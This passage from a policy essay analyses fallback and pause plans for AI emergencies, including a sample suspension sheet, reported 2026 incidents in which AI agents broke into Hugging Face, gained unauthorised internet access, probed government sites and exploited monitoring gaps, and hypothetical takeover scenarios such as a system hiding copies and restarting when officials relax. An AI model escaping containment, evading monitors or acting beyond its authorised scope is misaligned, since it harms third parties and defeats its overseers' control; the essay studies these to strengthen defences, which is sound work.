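1. Confirm the trigger. Someone checks that the report is genuine and meets the written condition. This should take minutes and have a time limit, because proving that the danger is real may take days. If the time runs out, the next step goes ahead anyway.
2. Take the reversible step. The person on duty takes the strongest action that the plan allows and the organization can undo.
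3. Record the reasons. A few lines should cover what people knew, how likely they thought the danger was, and what would change their minds. The record protects them from hindsight and gives the next shift something to check.
4. Set the next decision time. The record names the hour, the person who will decide, and what happens if nobody does.

South Korea's test approvals are a good example of a reversible step taken on limited evidence. A bad test could have sent infected people home, so the government compared each product with its own method before approving it and kept checking laboratories' accuracy afterward. The approvals were temporary, and officials stopped accepting applications on February 28, when several companies already had approval.

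### Ending the emergency

It is hard to know when to end an emergency measure, because a quiet period may mean that the danger has passed or only that the measure is working. Taiwan handled this by considering which measures its evidence applied to. By May 2020 it was recording no new local infections, so officials began to ease domestic limits, allowing up to 1,000 spectators at a professional baseball game from May 8. Most arriving travelers still had to quarantine for 14 days, as Taiwan CDC's *Prevention and Control of COVID-19 in Taiwan* describes. The lack of local cases was good evidence that attending baseball games was fairly safe, but not that it was safe to stop quarantining travelers from countries where the virus was spreading. The command center stayed open until May 2023.

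Ending a plan too early can undo its benefit. Richard Hatchett and colleagues (2007) studied 17 American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic and found that second waves came only after cities relaxed their main restrictions. Cities that had kept infections low were at greater risk, since more of their people could still catch the disease.

Other measures last too long because nobody wants to be responsible for ending them. In 2006, after a failed shoe bombing in 2001, American airports began requiring all passengers to take off their shoes, and they continued until July 2025. Officials are rarely blamed for the queues a precaution causes, but they may be blamed for the next attack if they drop it.

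The 2008 rescues show the value of planning the exit at the start. The dividend that banks paid on the government's investment rose from 5% to 9% after five years, which gave them a reason to repay it. Several of the largest banks repaid in June 2009, though probably more to escape the pay limits Congress had added. The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no built-in exit, and the government still controlled both companies more than 15 years later.

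A time limit on a legal power forces officials to reconsider it, but they still need a test for deciding whether to keep it. They should write the test before the emergency, when nobody knows whose project will be delayed. The decision also shouldn't rest entirely with the people who started the measure, who may not want to admit a false alarm, or with those losing money from it.

### The developer's activation sheet and stand-down test

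The invented developer's staff put the four steps on a single printed page, since the model can read the company's chat system. The engineer on duty fills it in during a tabletop exercise:

| Line on the sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| **What happened** | 02:10: the model tried to log in to a supplier's payroll system, and software stopped the task |
| **Is the report genuine?** | 02:20: yes, the original log shows the attempt |
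| **Can anyone show that the alert is false?** | 02:40: no |
| **Order** | 02:40: "Suspend now", which the engineer repeated |
| **Confirmed off** | 03:05: tools. 04:30: training and testing |
| **Chance that the danger is real** | 10% to 40%. A second attempt in the logs would raise it, and a customer's request to log in would lower it |
| **Next decision** | 08:00, by the head of safety or a deputy. The suspension continues until someone decides |

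The staff then write the stand-down test. A suspended model can't misuse its tools, so a quiet week proves nothing. They require three pieces of evidence before a restart:

- A team that didn't write the fix can explain the cause and reproduce the original failure on the isolated test machine.
- The repaired model gets through 3,000 runs of similar tasks without failing.
- Complete logs show no other unexplained contact with outside systems and no sign of a copy elsewhere.

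They chose 3,000 because a model that still failed once in 1,000 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

But the model does 2,000 tool tasks a day, so a failure rate just under one in 1,000 could still mean almost two failures a day. To rule out a rate of even one failure a month with the same confidence, they would need about 180,000 clean runs. The company can't do that many, so some of the evidence has to come from the restart itself. Tools come back last, for 200 tasks a day over two weeks, with a person approving every action outside the company's network. If the failure recurs, the suspension starts again without a vote.

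The head of safety decides whether to restart the model during the first 72 hours, and the three-person panel decides after that. The staff notice that the panel's other two members could outvote her, so they add a rule that the panel can't restart the model while any of the three pieces of evidence is missing.

They also set two time limits. Any extra approvals left over from the emergency expire after 30 days unless someone renews them in writing. If the model hasn't passed the test after 60 days, the full board must either allow a fixed amount of extra time or withdraw the model permanently.

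One engineer says she would hesitate to suspend the model if every mistake delayed the company by two weeks. The staff agree and add a shorter process for false alarms. If someone from a second team finds a harmless explanation within 72 hours, such as that a customer had asked the model to log in, the head of safety can restart everything the same day.

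## How AI fallback plans have performed so far

The best-known fallback plan in the AI industry was Anthropic's promise to pause. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, less than five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

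### Anthropic's promise to pause

The policy tied safeguards to capabilities. If a model could help someone make dangerous biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't do that in time, it had to pause. Anthropic left the safeguards for much more capable models largely undefined and hoped to know more by the time it needed them.

AI fallback plans have partly worked. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) explains that it also took such precautions when a model was close to a threshold but nobody could show that it had crossed it.

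Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because of the same doubt. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also complained that governments had acted slowly and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

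Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of AI development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

Whether this is right depends on how much a careful developer influences the others. Suppose its next model would add a 1% chance of catastrophe, and two careless rivals' models would add 2% each. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from about 5% to about 4%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than one percentage point, perhaps because they no longer have anyone's safeguards to copy. Anthropic has some influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one. But a company with that much influence might also persuade others to take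 a pause seriously.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable won't have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

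However, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think that honesty about these limits was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

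Many people had taken the promise literally. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

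Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable, highly capable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe and it has not yet matched them. Neither covers the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

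The new version requires a report on the models' risks every three to six months, which should help outsiders notice a danger. But it no longer commits the company to any particular action in a close race, so it is a weaker fallback plan than the version it replaced.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's plans faced a harder test from July onward. The July dates come from the company's own August technical report on the Hugging Face breach.

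| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | The largest run goes ahead |
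| September 20 | OpenAI finds that a research model has gained limited internet access |
| September 25 | News of a wider pause emerges, hours after OpenAI discloses that its agents acted in unexpected ways on government websites over the summer |
| September 28 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Training of the most capable models resumes |
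| October 23 | News of the restart emerges |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, without a government order, and customers apparently kept access to its existing products throughout.

| | August measures | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The Hugging Face breach | The model's internet access | Poor results in internal safety tests |
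| **What stopped** | Some training of the latest models for two weeks, and the largest run until August 28 | Training and testing of the most capable models, and their internal use with tools | The planned October release |
| **What continued** | Other training | Work on less capable models | Development of later versions |
| **What allowed a restart** | OpenAI's own judgment | Escape tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and a ban on live internet access during frontier training | No release of this version is known, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the report |

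OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then the victim, Hugging Face, had already gone public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack, as reported in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Good monitoring should have caught activity on that scale long before Hugging Face did.

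The response was fairly substantial once it began. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources toward safety. But OpenAI's written threshold for halting development covered only capability, so its published framework did not spell out a response to the break-in, and the company had to decide on one.

Detection was better in September, when OpenAI seems to have spotted the internet access quickly. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the pause from September 20, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the restart 11 days later. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to pause on September 25, just after the disclosure about government websites.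 Both dates can be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run first and then widened the pause, in which case the wider pause lasted between six and 11 days.

The incidents on government websites were milder than the July attack but took longer to become public. In one, agents found access keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they posted freely available information elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Condon also reports that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, claims that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of an effect on its systems.

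### How the September pause ended

When OpenAI paused training, it said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That is a weak condition for a stand-down because it doesn't specify what evidence would justify the confidence. The company's later work was more convincing. It told teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, reach the live internet and contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

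They succeeded in all three. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI repaired before restarting. OpenAI also claims it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That claim doesn't rule out a more difficult route, which a more capable model would probably find.

The most useful change is probably the new rule that frontier training must run without internet access. Models practice on stored copies of web pages instead. The rule protects against monitoring errors and escape attempts that nobody has thought of, though it can't protect against every flaw in the barrier itself.

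The independent evidence is less reassuring. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review shows that OpenAI's monitoring had missed things, which is a good reason for someone else to check the repairs. Because the review took place before the restart, it doesn't show that the weaknesses were still there in October.

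Outsiders couldn't have checked them before the restart anyway, because news of it came 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still in force, including a rival that had stopped work out of solidarity or a government deciding whether to step in.

OpenAI has described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. OpenAI used this fallback before the model had harmed anyone outside the company, even though it meant giving up a planned release. It is less clear whether the fallback fixed the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, which could mean either that the problem was fixed or that the test was easier. Comparing both models' results on the same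 test would settle this.

### Anthropic slows down without the promise

Anthropic also suspended some work in 2026. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests. On August 31 it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. Other training continued. A November post described stricter rules for testing and a temporary suspension of some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

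Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

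Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure to keep up with competitors.

These steps are what the old promise was supposed to produce, and they came nine months after Anthropic dropped it. That supports the company's claim that it could act responsibly without the promise. But Anthropic has not published a trigger or test for ending the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The intention may be sincere, but nobody outside the company could say what observation would change its mind.

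Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock market filing on October 26, where a false statement would carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but Anthropic still decides alone when it ends. The company agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. METR could settle much of this dispute by publishing whether the promised security work was finished before pretraining began.

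Other critics think the delay is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the delay a step in the right direction but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development to buy time for an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, which a six-week delay can't settle.

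Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in a November 22 essay that developers deal with the problem of pausing alone by agreeing on a limit to their models' capability and not passing it until they can monitor the models' behavior better. One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed collection. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

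This number may not reflect how dangerous a model is, because companies use different data and later training can make a model much more capable without changing its score at this stage. Pachocki accepts that developers would need to combine several measures, and the idea is still only a proposal. Employees of both companies have told Axios that leaders are discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company has announced a general decision.

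### What governments have prepared

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a response guide for companies that offer generative AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the guide's four severity levels and ten incident categories, which include AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering.

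The guide divides a response into the same four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction.

Using familiar phases is sensible because officials already know how they work. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, with thresholds and safeguards that developers set in advance. Anthropic has just loosened a similar policy, so China would need to enforce the requirement on every developer to avoid the same problem with competition.

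The RAND study by Somani and colleagues recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents acted outside anyone's control for several days, but the company could still contain them once it knew. Some people would call that a loss of control and others a serious security incident. Officials won't know whether to activate an emergency plan in such a case unless the plan defines loss of control clearly enough to classify it.

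Somani and colleagues also wanted developers to write procedures for escalating a warning and to practice them regularly. They said governments should consider mandatory reporting and give employees a protected way to raise concerns. For containment, they recommended fast, flexible measures, because ordinary cybersecurity tools may be insufficient and could fail completely if an AI system has already gained control of a lot of resources. The escapes in OpenAI's own tests support the concern that ordinary tools may be insufficient.

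Reporting has progressed the most. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour limit for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. All of these limits are much shorter than the 15 days in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. None would have helped much in July, because OpenAI took a week to discover that it had an incident to report.

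In November 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that the US government was "playing catch-up". A handful of companies had most of the technical expertise, and their voluntary agreements to share information already faced difficulties. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was a good start but left open who had the authority to do what. CNAS recommended contingency plans for particular AI emergencies, regular exercises with companies, and a permanent way to review incidents.

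A year later, the US government has started on some of this. It has agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which fits CNAS's advice to include adversaries, and the Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting system for companies. But when OpenAI's agents misbehaved on government websites, the warning to the agencies came from the company. The fullest public reviews of the July breach came from OpenAI, METR and Redwood, and no government board routinely reviews such incidents yet.

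### The record against the six conditions

The scores below are judgments based on public evidence, most of which comes from the companies themselves. METR's findings support the reported scale of the July attack, and METR and Redwood independently found the monitoring weaknesses, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the repairs.

| Condition | Anthropic's old promise | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic's November delay |
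|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The plan fits the event** | Missed: Anthropic decided that pausing alone could make a close race more dangerous | Missed: the published threshold covered capability, not this behavior | Met: the new rule removed live internet access | Unknown |
| **Someone notices the trigger** | Missed: the thresholds proved ambiguous | Missed: attribution took a week | Met on September 20, but the summer incidents emerged late | Unknown: no trigger is public |
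| **Someone with authority decides** | Unknown | Met | Met | Met |
| **The capability exists** | Unknown | Met for pausing, missed for containment | Met for pausing, missed for containment until the repairs | Met for delaying, unknown for the security work |
| **People know their part** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Someone can end the measures** | Unknown | Met, on OpenAI's judgment | Met, but with repairs that no outsider had verified | Unknown until January at the earliest |

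The companies did best at deciding to stop, which many people had expected to be the hardest part. But they stopped training runs, tests and planned releases, which customers didn't yet depend on, and they still controlled their own computers. No one has yet used an AI fallback plan in a national emergency, when officials might have to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks use every day, or find copies that its developer can't reach.

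## Where the comparison with war and pandemics breaks down

AI fallback plans have a short record, so planners have to borrow most of their evidence from other fields. Wasil and colleagues took their approach from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, because experts in those fields also prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. A scenario only has to be plausible to be worth preparing for. CNAS (2025) likewise treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to prepare for a quick response.

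In his Georgetown Security Studies Review article, Wasil acknowledges that biologists understand pathogens much better than AI researchers understand their models. The law confines dangerous biological research to verified facilities, while technology companies that tend to move fast build the most powerful AI. Pandemics all involve biological agents, whereas an AI emergency could come from terrorists, a foreign government or the AI system itself.

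*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ a lot. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make radical proposals easier to discuss, and help people spot policies that won't work, including successful nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

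She is right, but this defense could excuse almost any comparison, since both similarities and differences count in the comparison's favor. A stricter test is to ask why a lesson held in the original case and whether the same reason applies to AI.

### Hours instead of weeks

WHO's fastest emergency declaration came two days after a government announced an outbreak. Gruetzemacher warns that some AI incidents could move faster than people can make decisions, such as when many AI systems react to each other. A committee of outside experts would be little use in the first hour of such an incident. Nuclear planners, who expected to have only minutes, are a better model, and their experience favors pre-delegation.

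Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit breakers go further, because they act without anyone having to decide. He considers them unsuitable for the most drastic measures, because a false alarm would do too much damage. A switch that checks for danger once a minute and is wrong one time in a million would trip by mistake about once every two years. A developer could tolerate that rate for a switch that only cut off a model's tools, but it would be too high for one that cut off a country's electricity.

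Some losses of control would be slow. Gruetzemacher also describes one that takes years, as institutions come to depend on AI and people lose the skills to manage without it. Such a gradual change would not trip a circuit breaker, and Britain's experience with neglected reviews would be more relevant to it than anything from nuclear war.

### A hazard that can read the plan

Viruses evolve without knowing the containment plan, whereas an AI model might find the plan on the internet or in its developer's files and act on what it learned. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on many people's devices before officials contain it. A small program then watches the news and restarts the system when officials begin to relax.

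This is hypothetical, but it shows why a quiet period would be weaker evidence than it was in Taiwan in 2020. A lack of new cases there meant the virus probably wasn't spreading, because a virus can't hide cases to get restrictions lifted. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to eliminate the threat before they lift the measures that contain it.

It also complicates the lesson that a plan should be widely known. The best answer is to choose measures that work even if the system knows about them. Gruetzemacher suggests physical power plant switches that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots whose hardware stops working without regular permission from people. Publishing these measures might even deter a system that was assessing its chances of success. But drill times and the location of backup logs should stay secret, and military planners have much more experience with such secrecy than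 health officials do.

### Companies hold the controls

Continuity plans make sure that someone can always give a lawful order, but for AI, the people who can carry it out mostly work for private companies. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities and judged those involving privately owned AI infrastructure to be among the hardest to improvise. Governments seemed better placed for biological and cyber emergencies, where existing institutions could handle some of the response.

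Governments also lack information. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. New laws require companies to report incidents, but in the nonprofit's words, "reporting is not response", and officials still need a way to act on the reports they receive.

The difference from pandemics is one of degree, since private companies also made the vaccines, masks and ventilators. The failed ventilator contract is therefore a better guide for AI than the presidential line of succession. But a mask manufacturer doesn't usually know about an outbreak before the government does, whereas an AI developer's staff may be the first to see a dangerous capability. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with those employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They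 also consider the possibility that a developer's leaders use a very powerful model to seize power, in which case a government plan that relies entirely on the company's cooperation would be useless.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The hypothetical developer's suspension would be useless for a model that anyone can download. Wasil and colleagues describe a company that publishes a model's weights after its tests suggest that safeguards will stop people from using the model to make biological weapons. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back.

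Hatz reports that researchers who want to control AI through its computer chips see no direct nuclear parallel to copying a model. A country that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, but a model can be in a million places at once. Pandemics are a closer match because nobody can recall a virus or a released model. Health officials protect people with vaccines, treatment and early detection, and governments could similarly repair vulnerable software and screen orders for genetic material. These measures may not be enough, since the model in the scenario also helps its users evade the screening.

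Sencer's 1976 mistake of tying an irreversible step to a reversible one also becomes more relevant. A developer would repeat it by treating publication as the natural next step after a successful trial with vetted customers.

### Rivals who keep going

Sencer and Millar's preference for overreaction is easier to accept if a false alarm only costs money. But if Anthropic is right about close races between AI developers, a false alarm that leads a careful developer to pause could also make the world less safe. Governments face a milder version of this problem when they fear that reporting an outbreak will reduce their trade.

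Agreements made before an emergency are therefore more important for AI. Mengesha suggests that developers who file their planned responses in his proposed registry could also post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own trigger was met. But if stopping would cost a developer $50 million, and there is a 50% chance that anyone could prove it had ignored its trigger, the bond would need to exceed $100 million. Developers might respond by choosing triggers that are almost impossible to meet.

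In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An agreement to pause AI development would probably meet the same objection if it permanently protected the current leader's advantage.

### Emergencies that are hard to classify

A laboratory can usually establish whether two patients have the same virus, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents. Mengesha notes that AI has no equally clear categories. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's network but fails to improve itself, which might be harmless or the start of a disaster. He also thinks AI emergencies could be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error, as they did in other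 fields.

This makes it harder to copy a trigger such as WHO's, though governments argued about the pandemic phases even with a known virus. One alternative is to classify an emergency by its harm. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that causes death, injury or loss of property on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. That definition is clear enough for deciding who should be in charge, but using it as a trigger would start the response too late, after the harm had occurred.

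Officials can also borrow existing plans for the same kind of harm. Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's arrangements for financial crises to shocks that AI causes. A bank needs emergency funding whether or not AI caused its losses. Officials would still have to find and stop the cause. Gruetzemacher's framework requires different responses to an accident and to a system resisting control, but it doesn't explain how to tell them apart. Until someone can, it makes sense to begin with steps that suit both cases, such as saving records and isolating the affected computers.

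### What the historical record leaves out

Even if a lesson seems to apply to AI, the evidence for it may be weak, because failures attract more inquiries than successes. If 70 of 100 plans worked and 30 failed, and investigators studied 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, readers would find studies of 18 failures and seven successes. They would think that 72% of plans fail, when the real figure is 30%.

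Inquiries can also mistake ordinary faults for causes. Investigators found missed reviews and unfinished repairs in Britain after COVID-19, but they might have found just as many in a country that did well. Studies of preparedness scores partly avoid this problem by comparing many countries, but their results conflict.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Historians can describe SIOP-62 in detail because the government declassified many of the documents decades later. They know much less about current nuclear plans, which may no longer have the same faults or may have new ones.

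A plan that prevents an emergency may leave no evidence that it did. No country has used nuclear weapons in the 65 years since SIOP-62 took effect, which supporters of deterrence can credit to the plans and critics to luck. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 4.5% every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it can't show how much the plans reduced the risk.

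We also can't observe what would have happened without the plan, as Hatz's review acknowledges. A single case, such as the shrinking of France's mask reserve, can support several explanations.

The lessons about capability are the safest to apply to AI because they don't depend much on the number of past cases. An engineer can't stop a copy of an AI model that nobody has listed, just as a nurse can't wear a mask that nobody bought. Explanations of why leaders ignore plans deserve more caution. AI developers can partly make up for the shortage of historical cases by running their own drills.

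### Would any fallback work against a very capable system?

Some skeptics think the money and attention should go to prevention instead of fallback plans. Gruetzemacher writes that there has been little study of how to manage a loss of control because people assume it would be unmanageable, a view he attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares (2025). A system that could plan better than people would expect them to try to shut it down, and it could behave well until it had enough copies and influence to win. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the security meant to contain it.

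In that case no trigger would fire in time, and the people following the plan would be using tools that the system understood better than they did. Guillén suspected that fantasy documents do harm, and a fallback plan might too, by making leaders more willing to build a dangerous model.

The skeptics are probably right about a system like that. Mengesha also accepts that prevention does the most to reduce the risk of human extinction, but he asks where additional effort would help most, given that prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards hold in 99% of dangerous situations, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent situations is 63%. Real safeguards may be less reliable. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of the available legal and policy measures as uncertain.

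Most failures needn't involve an unstoppable system. Gruetzemacher divides the incidents that people could still bring under control into three classes by how drastic the response must be, and separates these from cases where regaining control is impossible. The last column is a rough judgment of what a fallback plan could achieve in each.

| Severity | Response | Prospects for a fallback plan |
|---|---|---|
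| **Class 0** | Monitor more closely, isolate the system, or shut down a single data center at most | Good, if the developer knows where every copy is running |
| **Class 1** | Cut off parts of the network, groups of data centers or robots | Uncertain, because copies may have reached devices that officials can't control |
| **Class 2** | Shut down critical infrastructure, including power | Poor, because the shutdown itself could harm billions of people |
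| **Control impossible to regain** | None that would work | None, so people have to prevent it or make infrastructure harder to seize beforehand |

The break-in at Hugging Face belongs near the top of this table, since OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew what they were doing. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, only seven of about 28 scenarios threatened human existence, even though the selection favored severe ones. A plan could therefore be useful in many scenarios besides the very worst, though these numbers don't measure how likely each one is.

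A lesser emergency can also be the early stage of a worse one. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. A developer might prevent the situation that skeptics consider hopeless if it can find and stop those computers within an hour, but probably not if it needs a week.

Preparing infrastructure could make fewer situations hopeless. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical systems even from a superintelligence. If that worked, it would also protect against a hostile state or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. Nobody has shown that it would work, so it's no reason to relax the safeguards on training.

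To avoid the overconfidence that skeptics worry about, a developer shouldn't count its fallback plan as a reason to train or release a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous. Much of what the plan needs, such as secure weights, reliable monitoring and a complete list of the model's copies, also helps with prevention. If the remaining work would take researchers away from making the model safe, the developer should hire other people to do it or delay the model.
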